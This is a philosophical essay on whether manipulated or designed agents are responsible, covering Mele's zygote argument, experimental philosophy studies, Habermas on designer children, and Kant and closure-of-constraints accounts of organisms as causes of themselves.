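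Fischer begins with John and Mary, a couple whose contraception fails. They name the baby Ernie, and thirty years later, in a deterministic universe, he performs some act while meeting every condition that compatibilists set. Fischer is inclined to call him responsible. He then gradually changes the story so that John and Mary wanted a child, or wanted one with quite specific traits, or had sex at that exact moment because they intended to ensure this act and believed that doing so would ensure it. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, and he sees no reason why replacing the couple with Diana should matter.

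In Fischer's second story, Mary goes to a fertility centre that is short of zygotes. A random-number generator picks her over another woman to receive one, and a robot with no conscious states and no goals installs it while she sleeps. Everything after that is deterministic. Fischer then supposes instead that Diana slips into the centre and installs the same zygote herself, with detailed plans for Ernie's future. He does not see how this could make any difference to Ernie.

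Fischer makes a good case that the maker's intention doesn't by itself affect whether Ernie is responsible. But someone who doubts that determined people are ever responsible will also doubt that John and Mary's son is. Fischer's starting case seems ordinary because contraception often fails, but it is set in a deterministic universe, and nobody knows whether ours is one. He doesn't claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible. He calls the result a "dialectical stalemate", because starting with John and Mary suggests that Ernie is responsible, while starting with Diana suggests that he isn't.

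In a later paper, which De Marco and Cyr date to 2017, Fischer explains why Ernie seems to lack something by arguing that our intuitions about manipulated people track their autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If autonomy means acting on motives that count as one's own, Ernie seems to have as much of it as the nurse, since his greed displaced no earlier motives. Fischer's explanation works better if autonomy also requires not living out somebody else's plan. Ernie is living out such a plan, but he could learn this and still not want to disown any of his motives.

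Patrick Todd argues that opponents of compatibilism need to show only that Ernie is *less* to blame because of Diana, not that he is blameless. If he is less to blame, the second premise implies that everyone in a deterministic universe is too. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney answer that a compatibilist can accept this. They seem right, because people who are less to blame can still be to blame. Calling everybody less blameworthy does sound odd, but Todd can say he is comparing them with people in a universe that isn't deterministic.

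In another argument, Todd puts God in Diana's place. God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones for selfish reasons. It would be outrageous for God to blame Ernie afterwards, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King objects that if Ernie weren't blameworthy, everyone's blame would be equally out of place, whereas God's seems especially wrong. King's objection is convincing, because a man who talked his friend into a burglary is in no position to blame him for it, but the householder can still blame them both.

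### Blaming the difference on Diana

A *soft-line* reply accepts that Ernie is not responsible, or not fully responsible, and looks for a difference between him and ordinary people. Bypassing can't be that difference, so the obvious candidate is Diana's involvement. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) say the central idea of views that focus on the manipulator is that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility.

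De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, describe several ways to develop this idea. Marcela Herdova says that Ernie is Diana's tool. Robyn Repko Waller thinks a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if somebody else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless he deliberately got them to intend it. Waller's condition is too broad, because people influence one another on purpose all the time. If you go to a party because the host sincerely invited you, she intended you to come and brought it about, but you are still fully responsible for going.

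Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that the source of an act is whatever has the strongest causal connection to it. They judge this strength partly by how well changes in the cause predict changes in the effect when everything else stays the same. For example, an expert marksman's choice of target predicts where the bullet will land better than a beginner's does. They also consider how well the connection holds when circumstances change. A shot in the heart will usually kill a person even if a doctor is nearby, but a shot in the leg may not. They conclude that Diana's decision is more strongly connected to Ernie's act than Ernie's own decision is, so she is the source of it.

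Tierney and David Glick object that the two measures can pick out different people. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons his target's dinner on a Thursday. The boss's decision would still lead to the death in a wider range of circumstances, because he could hire someone else if the assassin failed. But the assassin's decision is a better guide to the details, since he chose the poison and the day. Neither decision has the stronger connection on both measures, so neither man seems to be the source. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither is responsible. The example also casts doubt on whether there must be only one source. Most people would blame both men, and nobody would excuse the assassin on the grounds that the boss had planned the murder.

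Gideon Yaffe suggests that typical manipulators, unlike natural causes, watch how their victim is developing and are ready to step in if he goes off course, so fewer lives are open to him. This explains well what is wrong with a controlling parent. It fits Mele's Diana less well, because she relies on a calculation made before Ernie was born and never has to step in.

Views that focus on the manipulator also have trouble with natural forces. In a variant of Sally's story, an electromagnetic storm passes over the house of an equally kind woman, Natalie, and changes her values in the same way. Nobody manipulated Natalie, but if Sally is not responsible for killing her neighbour, it is hard to see why Natalie would be. Deery and Nahmias accept that Natalie is responsible. De Marco and Cyr add the case of a novice surgeon who tries to turn a kind woman into a killer and succeeds by luck. His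 later patients die or end up with odd new traits. He had hardly any control over the result, yet his victim seems no more to blame than Sally.

Both views can excuse Sally, but only a bypassing view can excuse Natalie, and only a view about manipulators can excuse Ernie. One could accept both excuses, since there can be more than one reason why someone isn't to blame. But if a natural force had assembled Ernie's zygote, he would be an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and few people would think of excusing him without an argument. This suggests that people feel he isn't to blame largely because Diana is involved.

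In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Stephen Kearns uses a dilemma to argue that Mele's argument is no threat to compatibilism. According to De Marco and Cyr, Kearns reasons that if the manipulation takes away Ernie's responsibility, Ernie differs from ordinary people and the second premise is false. If it does not, it should be possible to leave Diana out and still describe a determined person who intuitively isn't responsible. Kearns tries several such cases, and they don't produce that intuition. Mele's supporters could answer that Diana draws attention to causes present in every determined life. That is possible, but her role in the story could also distort our judgment, so they need another reason to trust the intuition.

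### Whether determinism is the problem

In 2015, Mickelson raised a different objection, that the zygote argument is invalid, meaning that its conclusion could be false even if both premises were true. Even if the premises show that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, it does not follow that determinism prevents them from being free. Similarly, nobody in Norway can run a mile in one minute, but being in Norway does not prevent them from doing so.

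Mickelson thinks Ernie is unfree because of *constitutive luck*, or luck in what one is like, and not because of deterministic laws. On this view, Ernie did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. If that is right, free will is impossible in any universe. Strawson reached much the same conclusion without appealing to a goddess who designs an agent.

Pereboom's argument avoids this gap by claiming that determination by outside factors best *explains* why Plum is not responsible, but he then has to show that it explains the cases better than luck does. De Marco has tried to repair Mele's argument. *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* rejects one of his repairs. It also says that Mickelson's main interest was in how surprisingly hard it is to get from the claim that freedom and determinism never occur together to the claim that causes beyond our control are the reason, rather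 than in Mele's argument itself.

To test whether determinism matters, De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's about Paru, a kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours. Manipulators change her values as they changed Sally's, but her world is not deterministic. Until the last moment, she could choose to kill one twin, choose to kill the other, or lose consciousness. She kills the first. Nothing determined her to do so, and she could have done otherwise, but she seems no more responsible than Sally. So determinism can't be what excuses Sally, and libertarians who think Paru is not responsible have to explain why, just as compatibilists do.

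It is harder to do the same with Ernie. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case in which someone designs a person from the start but leaves his choice undetermined. They think it is difficult to write one in which he meets libertarian conditions but still doesn't seem responsible. Anselm's angel helps show why. God gave the angel both of its motives, but people are much readier to hold it responsible once they hear that it was really up to the angel which one it acted on. If Diana had left it open whether Ernie would poison his aunt or ask her for a loan, Reid would have said that the poisoning was Ernie's own doing. So removing determinism changes how some readers judge Ernie, though it makes no such difference for Paru.

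### What ordinary people think of Ernie

The zygote argument relies on a feeling about one story, and Florian Cova ran a series of online experiments to test how many people share it. Earlier researchers had studied stories in which someone is manipulated after birth. In 2012, Chandra Sripada told participants about Bill, whom a Dr Z takes from an orphanage and raises to hate and kill a Mrs White. Participants held Bill less responsible than a Bill who had not been raised this way, and they were less likely to think that the killing came from his *deep self*, the values he really holds. When Sripada added that Bill knew right from wrong and that his core values permitted the killing, most participants said he had killed her of his own free will.

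Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, asked whether the same thing happens when the designer does all her work before the person is born. He predicted that manipulation would reduce blame more than praise, because people tend to assume that everyone is good deep down, so a murder would seem less truly Bill's own than a kindness. In a pilot study, 391 participants read Sripada's story or a version in which Bill saves Mrs White, and rated his responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3. Manipulation lowered the average rating from 2.61 to 1.29 when he killed her, but only from 1.44 to 1.31 when he saved her.

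Cova based the first main study, with 532 participants, on Mele's story. A goddess called Diane creates a zygote, knowing for certain that it will become a man called Bill who will kill his aunt for his inheritance on his thirtieth birthday. In a second version, she sees only a 95 per cent chance that he will kill her. In a third, she decides not to create a different person, and Bill is born in the usual way. Other participants read versions in which Bill gives his inheritance to create a homeless shelter.

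Of the participants who read that Diane had created Bill with certain knowledge, 88 per cent gave ratings on the responsible side of the scale. When Bill killed his aunt, his average score was 1.90 if Diane was certain, 2.23 if she was 95 per cent sure, and 2.73 if she hadn't created him. The first two scores did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the third. When he founded the shelter, his scores did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

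In the second study, with 1,111 participants, Cova made it clearer that Diane predicts the future from the laws of nature, and replaced the murder with a milder act. Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. This time, 78 per cent of those in the original-design condition held him responsible, and it made no significant difference whether Diane had created him or whether she was certain. Cova suspected that mentioning a goddess who could have stopped Bill was lowering the scores, so he gave another 255 people a version of the story without her. When Bill kept the wallet, he scored 1.25 in this version, compared with 0.85 when Diane had created him. When he returned it, the two scores were almost the same.

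These results count against the view that the first premise is obvious. Most participants rejected it, and those who read about the murder blamed Bill only somewhat less, which fits Todd's modest argument better than Mele's. The results for good acts are also hard to reconcile with the idea that design stops an act from being the agent's own, because we would then expect Bill to lose credit for them too.

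Cova's further conclusion, that these intuitions have nothing to do with determinism, is too strong. In the first study, when participants rated only how much blame Bill deserved for the murder, they gave 1.74 if Diane was certain and 2.28 if she was 95 per cent sure, a significant difference. His deep-self explanation has mixed support. It correctly predicted that design would matter more for bad acts. But participants in the first study also thought that founding the shelter came less from Bill's deep self when Diane had created him, yet they gave him no less credit for it.

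The main studies also leave out the creator's purpose, which is important in Mele's story. Mele's Diana makes Ernie because she wants the event. Cova's Diane creates Bill knowing what he will do, but participants never read that she wants him to do it. So these studies are about being made by someone who knows the future, and provide little evidence about being made for a purpose. Dr Z had a purpose, and manipulation made a bigger difference in his story, but he also spent years training Bill. In 2013, Adam Feltz used Pereboom's cases and found that, after controlling for the manipulator's intention, participants tended to hold manipulated people responsible. This suggests that a manipulator's purpose affects people's judgments.

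No survey can show whether people are *right* to let a purpose affect their judgement. Mele doubts that untrained people's views on such complicated matters are worth much, and would prefer to ask people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided about compatibilism. Cova replies that the idea of moral responsibility comes from ordinary life, so philosophers have no special access to the truth about it. He adds that he is an expert himself and has never felt that Ernie lacks responsibility.

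### Purpose and chance

Suppose that Diana installs a zygote in one universe and Fischer's robot installs an identical zygote in another universe that is otherwise the same. Both Ernies grow up in the same way, and each poisons his aunt after the same deliberation. The argument from production applies equally to both, because it doesn't require the producer to intend anything. If the argument is sound, neither Ernie is the ultimate source of the poisoning. If it fails because a person's nature is his own wherever it came from, Diana's wishes don't make her Ernie's nature any less his. Either way, the Ernie made for a purpose is no less the source of his act than the Ernie made by chance.

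Diana's purpose adds a second culprit. She is guilty of the aunt's death, while the robot is guilty of nothing, and she is in no position to reproach Ernie for it. If Ernie found out about her, he would also have a grievance that the robot's Ernie could not have. De Marco and Cyr mention David Alm's proposal that a person who has reason to resent being manipulated is therefore not responsible. That seems to confuse what a person is owed with what he owes to others. A man whose parents brought him up to steal has every reason to resent them, but he still owes his victims their money.

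A maker can take more away from an agent if she stays to enforce her purpose. After Diana creates Ernie, what he does still depends on his circumstances, and he might have spared his aunt if she had offered to pay his debts. If Diana had kept watch and corrected him whenever he began to soften, that offer would not have saved his aunt.

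## A child with chosen traits: whether design by others undermines authorship

Unlike Ernie, who could live his whole life without hearing of Diana, a daughter whose parents had picked her traits would probably find out, because she would grow up in their house. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003, first published in German in 2001) that this knowledge could make it hard for her to see her life as her own.

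Suppose the nurse discovers at thirty that her parents paid a clinic to alter her genes before she was born. They wanted a soft-hearted daughter who would look after them when they were old. The rest of her history is the same, including the sick grandmother and the year of thinking. Habermas accepts altering an embryo's genes to prevent a terrible disease, because doctors can reasonably assume that the future person would agree. He objects to parents acting on their own preferences about what sort of person their child should be.

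### What parents can choose now

The nurse's clinic is imaginary. Companies now sell tests that score the embryos a couple already have from IVF, so that the couple can decide which one to implant. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that parents can compare embryos by their predicted risks of thousands of diseases and their odds of particular traits.

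The predictions are weak and disputed. In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics claimed that choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos instead of an average one would add about 5 IQ points, or about 7 with ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) compares this with a 2019 study that put the gains at about 2.5 and 3 points. It also reports that the main American body of fertility doctors called such screening "nascent and unproven" in December 2025, and that an advertising watchdog found the company's evidence inadequate, a decision Nucleus said it would appeal. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* says that some of the supposedly genetic effects behind these scores aren't biological, because people with similar genes also tend to live in similar places and circumstances.

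Parents who choose an embryo are rather like Leibniz's God. Their daughter can't complain that they gave her the wrong nature, because if they had chosen differently, they would have had a different child. Habermas's main argument concerns someone who can imagine herself without the alteration, so it fits gene editing better than selection. He objects to selection too, because the parents will accept a child only if it meets their criteria. The daughter might also be troubled to learn why they picked her.

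### A second author

Habermas makes two claims about the designed child, and the first concerns how she understands herself. He thinks people take responsibility for their lives by looking critically at what has shaped them and deciding how to go on. To do this, a person must see herself as "the irreducible origin of her own actions and aspirations".

According to Habermas, a person can see herself as the author of her own life, despite having parents and an upbringing, because her body began to develop before anyone started to educate her, and nobody planned it. She can contrast this with what other people have made of her. He draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people can begin something new by acting because each birth is a new beginning. If a person's parents chose her traits, their intention replaces that unplanned beginning, and she may feel that they are co-authors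 of her life.

Habermas thinks unchosen genes help the nurse to feel independent of other people. He doesn't claim that they make her an ultimate source of her acts.

One objection is that genes do not fix a life plan. A soft-hearted woman might become a nurse, a vet or a writer of sentimental novels. Wienmeister (2022) argues in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that critics who accuse Habermas of genetic determinism wrongly read him as making a point about empirical conditions, and about means and ends. Habermas's book supports her, since it says the change would occur in the person's mind when she learned of the design, however much or little her genes had fixed.

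Habermas's argument depends on how people would react to being designed, and he admits that they might get used to it and say "so what?" He also thinks that a child who makes her parents' hopes her own would not feel alienated. He claims only that we can't rule out that a child might reject those hopes.

Parents might try to prevent the harm by not telling their child that they chose her traits. Habermas, answering the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, says they would then be deceiving her as well as designing her. That is a good reason not to deceive her, but it doesn't show that the design harms a child who never learns of it.

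### Why upbringing is different

The nurse's parents also shaped her by praising her for sitting with her grandmother. Habermas thinks upbringing differs from genetic design because a child can challenge it. Her parents were addressing her and had reasons, even if she was too young to understand them. At fifteen she could have asked why this was always her job and never her sister's, and at thirty she can still decide that they took advantage of her and try to change. He calls a genetic programme, by contrast, "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". She can argue with her parents about having chosen it, but the argument won't alter her genes.

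The contrast between upbringing and genes is too sharp. Children acquire a first language and many of their fears before they can dispute anything, and criticising their parents later doesn't remove an accent. The nurse, meanwhile, made herself braver without changing whatever genes had helped to make her timid, and she could try to become less soft-hearted in the same way.

Habermas discusses a similar case, in which parents drill a gifted child in tennis or music before she is old enough to refuse, and she later wants a different life. He allows that the effects may be as irreversible as those of genetic design. But he says that in that case the drilling is open to the same criticism, so it can't excuse the design. This reply is consistent, but it means the important question is whether the child can later revise what her parents did. Some chosen genes may leave her freer to do so than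 some kinds of upbringing.

Habermas's own model for taking charge of one's life can also apply to a designed child. He takes it from Kierkegaard, who wrote that an ethical person may call himself "his own editor". An editor may work on material he didn't write. If taking charge of a life is like editing, the nurse can do it with traits her parents chose, provided she has enough freedom to make changes.

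### Whether she is her designers' equal

Habermas's second claim is that a designed person might no longer see herself as the equal of her designers. This could happen even if she felt she was the sole author of her life. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents. They will always owe their parents their existence, but Habermas thinks this debt doesn't extend to what they are like. A designed daughter also owes her parents some of her character, and she can never reverse the relationship by designing them. He thinks people can regard one another as equals only if none of them depends irreversibly on another.

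That seems too strict. A woman can't teach her old schoolteacher to read, but her vote counts for as much as his. The nurse may one day have to decide which care home her parents should live in. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher points to test-tube babies who have grown up, and argues that people could treat designed children as equals too. Habermas replies that he worries about how the designed person would see herself, not about discrimination by others. So his second claim, like his first, depends on her reaction.

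Habermas does not think God's creatures have the same problem. Nobody expects to be God's equal, and he says God can give form to human life without interfering with human self-determination. The problem arises when another human being takes God's place. This explains why a believer might resent her parents for designing her but not resent God. It doesn't make her any more the author of her life, though. The nurse's parents chose one trait, whereas Leibniz's God chose a world knowing everything she would do in it. Habermas says God determines people by enabling and obliging them to be free, but the argument from production is about whether any maker could do that.

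### Unchosen genes and useful ones

Habermas reports that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, doubted that design would make a difference. The nurse didn't choose her genes in either version of her story. Whether she got her soft heart from the clinic or because her mother happened to marry a soft-hearted man, she would have to decide what to do with it.

Habermas argues that when parents choose a child's genes, they become responsible for them. A daughter who wants to be an athlete can demand to know why they gave her musical talent instead. The parents' responsibility does distinguish her from a child whose genes nobody chose, but it doesn't show that her decisions are less her own.

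He also says that once parents can choose a child's genes, even a child whose genes nobody altered can see them as the result of a decision, because her parents could have altered them and didn't. This is awkward for his answer, because if an unplanned beginning is as important as he thinks, children could lose it even if their parents never use the technology.

Birnbacher also argued that people would have no reason to refuse general abilities, such as a better memory, since these seem to enlarge their choices. Habermas concedes that his argument against co-authorship works only if the chosen genes narrow the child's options, and that general abilities are less dangerous than particular talents or dispositions. But he denies that parents can know what will help. Someone who can't forget may suffer for it, and a very clever child may provoke envy or become endlessly ambitious. Habermas is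 right that parents can't predict this, but they can't predict how moving to another country will affect a child either. Their ignorance is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make someone given a better memory any less the author of her life.

### Whose compassion it is

Theories of autonomy differ on whether the nurse's compassion is her own. Harry Frankfurt holds that a motive is a person's own if she endorses it. The nurse wants to look after people, and she also wants this desire to move her, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *higher-order* desire. On this theory, her compassion is hers whether it came from the clinic or from living with her grandmother, and any created agent can govern itself if it can evaluate its own motives. But a designer could supply the endorsement too. If her parents had also made her inclined to endorse her compassion, she would pass Frankfurt's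 test just as easily.

*Historical* theories add a condition about the past. The philosopher John Christman holds that the nurse must also still accept the motive after reflecting on how she acquired it. Suppose her sister went through the same clinic. The nurse learns the truth and still wants to be soft-hearted, while her sister comes to feel controlled by her compassion and wants to be rid of it. On Christman's view, the nurse governs herself when she acts on compassion and her sister doesn't. The same condition applies to people nobody designed, since a woman with unchosen genes might disown her compassion after thinking about how her parents had praised her into it. So a created agent can be autonomous if it could learn how it was made and still accept the motives it was given.

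But she would have to reflect on her history using habits of thought that she also received. Habermas mentions docility as a trait that parents might choose. A daughter might accept what her parents did because they chose to make her docile. Christman could reply that docility has damaged her ability to reflect. He would then need to say which influences damage that ability and which help to form it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this very hard to do without assuming an answer to what autonomy is.

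On *relational* theories, self-government depends partly on how others treat the agent, because they can keep her from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own views. These theories come closest to Habermas's worries, but they give more weight than he does to what happens after birth. If the nurse's parents treat her every wish to do something else as a manufacturing fault, she may never learn to trust her own judgement. If they tell her what they once hoped for and leave the decision to her, she may trust her judgement as much as other people trust theirs. Parents who conceived a child in the usual way to have someone to look after them could do the same damage. Relational theories therefore imply that having a maker doesn't rule out autonomy for a created agent, but that a maker can prevent it by never letting the agent develop its own views.

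### Being influenced and being governed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between control and influence with an army that dictates which laws a president must approve. An adviser might get him to approve a law, but only by persuading him that it was good. Once the army has taken over, he will sign a law whether or not he thinks it is good. This suggests that one person governs another when the other person's actions no longer depend on that person's own judgement.

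By this standard, the clinic influenced the nurse but didn't govern her. It made other people's suffering matter more to her, but she still spent a year working out what to do about it. Her parents would have come closer to governing her by threatening to disown her if she left home. They could also have governed her without threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, and concludes that her "programmers" would govern her. Choosing a docile daughter could have a similar effect, so docility is a more worrying trait to choose than compassion or a good memory.

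Incompatibilists will object that Ernie's act also depended on his judgement, although Diana had settled in advance what he would decide. But the nurse's parents don't have Diana's knowledge. They wanted someone to look after them in their old age, and their daughter may well use the compassion they paid for to care for strangers in a distant hospital instead.

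## Kant's tree: living things as causes and effects of themselves

The clinic that chose the nurse's soft heart only altered some genes in an embryo. Her body then built itself out of what her mother ate and later what she ate, whereas a clockmaker has to cut every wheel. Kant emphasized this difference in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Two years earlier he had compared a person whose acts all have earlier causes to a turnspit. He now argued that even a tree differs from a turnspit in one respect, because a living thing is both cause and effect of itself.

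Kant thought a tree produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees of the same kind, so the species keeps itself going. It produces itself as an individual by growing, since it turns water, air and soil into wood and leaves. Its parts also keep one another alive. For example, the tree makes its leaves, but it will die if it loses them repeatedly.

The first way matters least here, because the parent tree and the seedling are two different trees. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the book, Kant adds that offspring in our experience always have the same organisation as their parents, which if anything supports step 1 of the argument from production. The other two ways concern a single tree, and they have no parallel in a watch. One wheel in a watch moves another but didn't make it, and a watch can't replace its own broken wheels.

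Kant did not claim to know that nature really works like this. We normally explain a whole by its parts, but in a tree the whole also seems to explain the parts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we can understand this only by comparing it to design, where a maker has an idea of the whole and makes the parts to fit. He denied that the comparison entitles anyone to conclude that somebody designed the tree. Kant distinguishes saying that only a cause with intentions could produce certain things from saying that human minds can make sense of them only by imagining such a cause, and he asserts only the second. A botanist should ask what leaves are for, because the question helps her research, but for all she knows the tree is mechanism through and through. (Schelling rejected this limit and held, on the reading in Ouyang's *The Becoming-Life-of-Life* (2025), that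 organisation is real in nature itself.)

### Closure of constraints

Some biologists and philosophers now try to describe Kant's circle without a designer, real or imagined. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, start by defining a *constraint*, which is something that channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. Suppose that A turns into B. C is a constraint on this process, at a time scale τ, if it meets two conditions:

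1. A turns into B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at time scale τ.

An enzyme, for example, can speed up a reaction that would otherwise take centuries, and it returns to its original form afterwards. It will eventually break down, so it counts as a constraint only over the shorter time the reaction takes.

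Constraints wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint *depends* on another if the second channels a process that makes or repairs the features the first needs to do its work. A set of constraints has *closure* if every member depends on another member and has another member depending on it. The set must also not split into two sets that each have closure, because those would be two systems.

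The nurse's heart, blood vessels and gut make a simplified example. Montévil and Mossio count the heart's architecture, including its shape, fibres and electrical wiring, as a constraint because it turns chemical energy into a push and is the same after a beat as before. The heart seems to break the definition by giving the blood energy as well as channelling it, but they reply that this energy comes from chemicals in the heart's muscle cells, some of which are used up in each beat. The vessels direct oxygen to every part of the body, and their layout doesn't change in the time the blood takes to go round. The lining of the gut lets food into the blood without being part of the food.

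Over longer periods all three wear out. The gut's lining lasts less than a week, and the gut can renew it only because the heart and vessels bring oxygen. The heart and vessels repair themselves with materials that came in through the gut. So each of the three supplies something the other two need to keep working.

Montévil and Mossio's full definition is stricter. Each constraint must depend directly on another, meaning that the other channels the last step in making or repairing it. The last step in repairing the heart happens inside its cells, where ribosomes assemble new proteins, so a proper description would include the ribosomes and much else. They admit that biologists usually lack a complete list of these constraints.

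Many natural cycles don't have closure in this sense. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds, but the sun and the shape of the ground direct the water, and the cycle maintains neither. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles and tornadoes also sustain a cycle of processes without necessarily having a closure of constraints. A car engine has constraints, because its cylinders direct the force of the burning fuel. But cars don't build these constraints, as *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) points out, whereas cells build theirs.

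The Stoics could have used this idea to explain why the nurse's nature is her own in a way that fire's nature isn't the fire's. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wick. Chrysippus's cylinder does even less to maintain itself, since rolling doesn't keep it round. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) accordingly places the change from passive burning to active self-maintenance between a flame and a cell. But this explanation would also group a tree with the nurse, and the Stoics wanted only rational beings in that group.

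### What closure does to Kant's limit

Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* that closure gives purposes a natural basis. *Life as Plasmas* calls it a causal fact that an organism's parts exist for the sake of the whole. If this is right, Kant was too cautious about attributing purposes to living things.

Closure does solve one of Kant's puzzles, which was how a whole could cause the parts that make it up. The nurse's heart keeps her gut working today, and her gut supplies what her heart will need for repairs next week, so every cause comes before its effect. It's less clear that closure shows what the parts are *for*. The heart is there partly because of what it does for the body that maintains it, and in that sense it does exist "for the sake of the whole". But Kant was asking whether we could know of anything more like an intention, and closure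 gives no evidence of that.

Closure can also be hard to establish. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that nobody can observe it directly, because it is a relation among processes and constraints that depends on how researchers describe the system. The paper recommends that researchers treat closure as a hypothesis about a particular target. To test it, they should disturb the suspected constraints, check that the disturbance hasn't just damaged the organism in general, and report how strong the evidence is instead of giving a yes or no.

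### Made by others, kept going by oneself

A being can have closure even if something else produced it. Before the nurse was born, her mother's lungs and gut supplied her with oxygen and food. Then she began to breathe and digest for herself, and her body has since replaced most of its matter. But she still needs air and food from outside. Montévil and Mossio stress that closure isn't independence, and that every organism relies on constraints it doesn't maintain.

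In this modest sense, the nurse is a cause of herself, because her body last year helped to produce her body now. Nietzsche's joke about Baron Münchhausen doesn't apply, since this doesn't require anything to exist before it exists.

But she inherited the pattern by which her body does this. Suppose monks copy out a worn prayer book, replacing each page until none of the originals is left. They made every page, but they didn't write the prayers. The nurse's self-maintenance traces back to an embryo that others produced, just as her habits traced back to a child who hadn't chosen her temperament.

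Closure is more useful to someone who denies step 3. They have to distinguish what belongs to an agent from what is outside it, and critics may suspect that any such line is arbitrary. Closure gives them a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another. The nurse's heart is part of her, and her grandmother's chair is not, because her heart and the rest of her maintain each other. Compassion is harder to classify, since a person can survive without it.

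### From staying alive to acting

We don't ordinarily say that a tree acts when it repairs its bark. The nurse's body maintains the processes that digest her lunch, but she doesn't decide to digest it. A hunger striker is acting, even though his action may kill him. So self-maintenance isn't enough for action, and an action doesn't have to help maintain the agent.

Closure also mainly explains how a living thing stays as it is. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) contrasts this with the history of living things, in which what they can do changes over time. The nurse's resignation has more to do with her history than with how she maintains herself.

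Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight criteria that they think would together make a physical system a cause of its own actions:

1. *Thermodynamic autonomy*: a boundary, such as a membrane or skin, keeps the system physically distinct from its surroundings.
2. *Persistence*: it lasts long enough to have effects.
3. *Endogenous activity*: some of what it does starts from within.
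4. *Holistic integration*: its parts affect one another so much that no single part can count as the cause.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy*: the state of its smallest parts doesn't fix what happens next.
6. *Multiple realisability*: different arrangements of the small parts can form the same larger pattern, and the pattern makes the difference.
7. *Historicity*: natural selection and learning have shaped its responses.
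8. *Agent-level normativity*: things can be good or bad for the system as a whole.

The criteria are matters of degree, and bacteria meet some of them. Biologists have traced the pathway in a bacterium from the receptors that detect food to the tail that propels it. But the state of the cell's metabolism alters how this pathway works, so the same chemical can have different effects at different times. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the pathway alone doesn't cause the bacterium to swim. That seems right, though one could still attribute the swimming to the pathway and the metabolism together, rather than to the bacterium as a whole.

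Potter and Mitchell's seventh criterion is a problem for anyone hoping to refute the argument from production. On their account, food is good for a bacterium, and the bacterium swims towards it because its ancestors survived by doing so. They say that organisms get their causal power from the record of their own past and their ancestors' past. The nurse's mother could accept all of this, since a created agent has no control over its ancestors. Potter and Mitchell can answer that they are explaining how an agent can act for its own reasons, not how it can be an ultimate source. They treat agent causation as necessary for free will but not sufficient, because free will also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

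Kevin Mitchell tells a longer version of the story in *Free Agents* (2023). He begins with the first cells and argues that evolution gradually gave organisms more control over their actions, until humans could examine their own motives and, within limits, change them. On this view, the nurse's year of thinking is a late and elaborate form of the control that began with cells swimming towards food.

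Growth, however, is not an early form of action. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, rejects the literal claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development. If he is right, Kant's growing tree produces itself, but not on purpose.

### Flies with nothing to look at

Experimenters can test whether an animal starts anything itself or only reacts. For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to copper hooks and attached each one to an instrument that measured how hard it tried to turn left or right. Each fly flew on the spot inside a small drum for 30 minutes. The first of three groups of 13 saw only a blank white wall, and nothing they did changed what they saw. For the second group, trying to turn moved a black stripe around the drum, and for the third it moved an evenly dashed pattern.

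If flies only respond to stimuli, any turns in the first group should have come from random noise. These flies kept trying to turn in short bursts, and the researchers analysed the intervals between them. If the bursts had come at random at a steady rate, long pauses would have been rare, but the flies often paused for a long time. A random process whose rate also varied at random could reproduce the long pauses but not their order. When the researchers shuffled the intervals, the sequences seldom kept their original structure, so the length of a pause depended partly on earlier ones. The researchers also forecast the turning better with nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes.

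Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns could not come from noise alone and that something in the fly's brain, which they called an initiator, was starting them. A later paper, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, revisits the experiment and also describes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness.

The result counts against Aristotle's suggestion that an animal's surroundings may cause the inner motions that lead it to move. The first group's surroundings barely changed for half an hour. The result doesn't count against his point about food, since the flies had spent the night with a few grains of sugar. Maye and colleagues also think the flies were probably trying to escape, so being stuck to a hook may have been a stimulus. But the hook was there throughout, so it can't explain why a fly turned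 at one moment rather than another.

The experiment gives little support to someone who denies step 2. Maye and colleagues describe the initiator as largely deterministic and think its output is unpredictable because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. They call this genuine spontaneity, but thunderstorms are also hard to predict, and nobody thinks they decide where to go.

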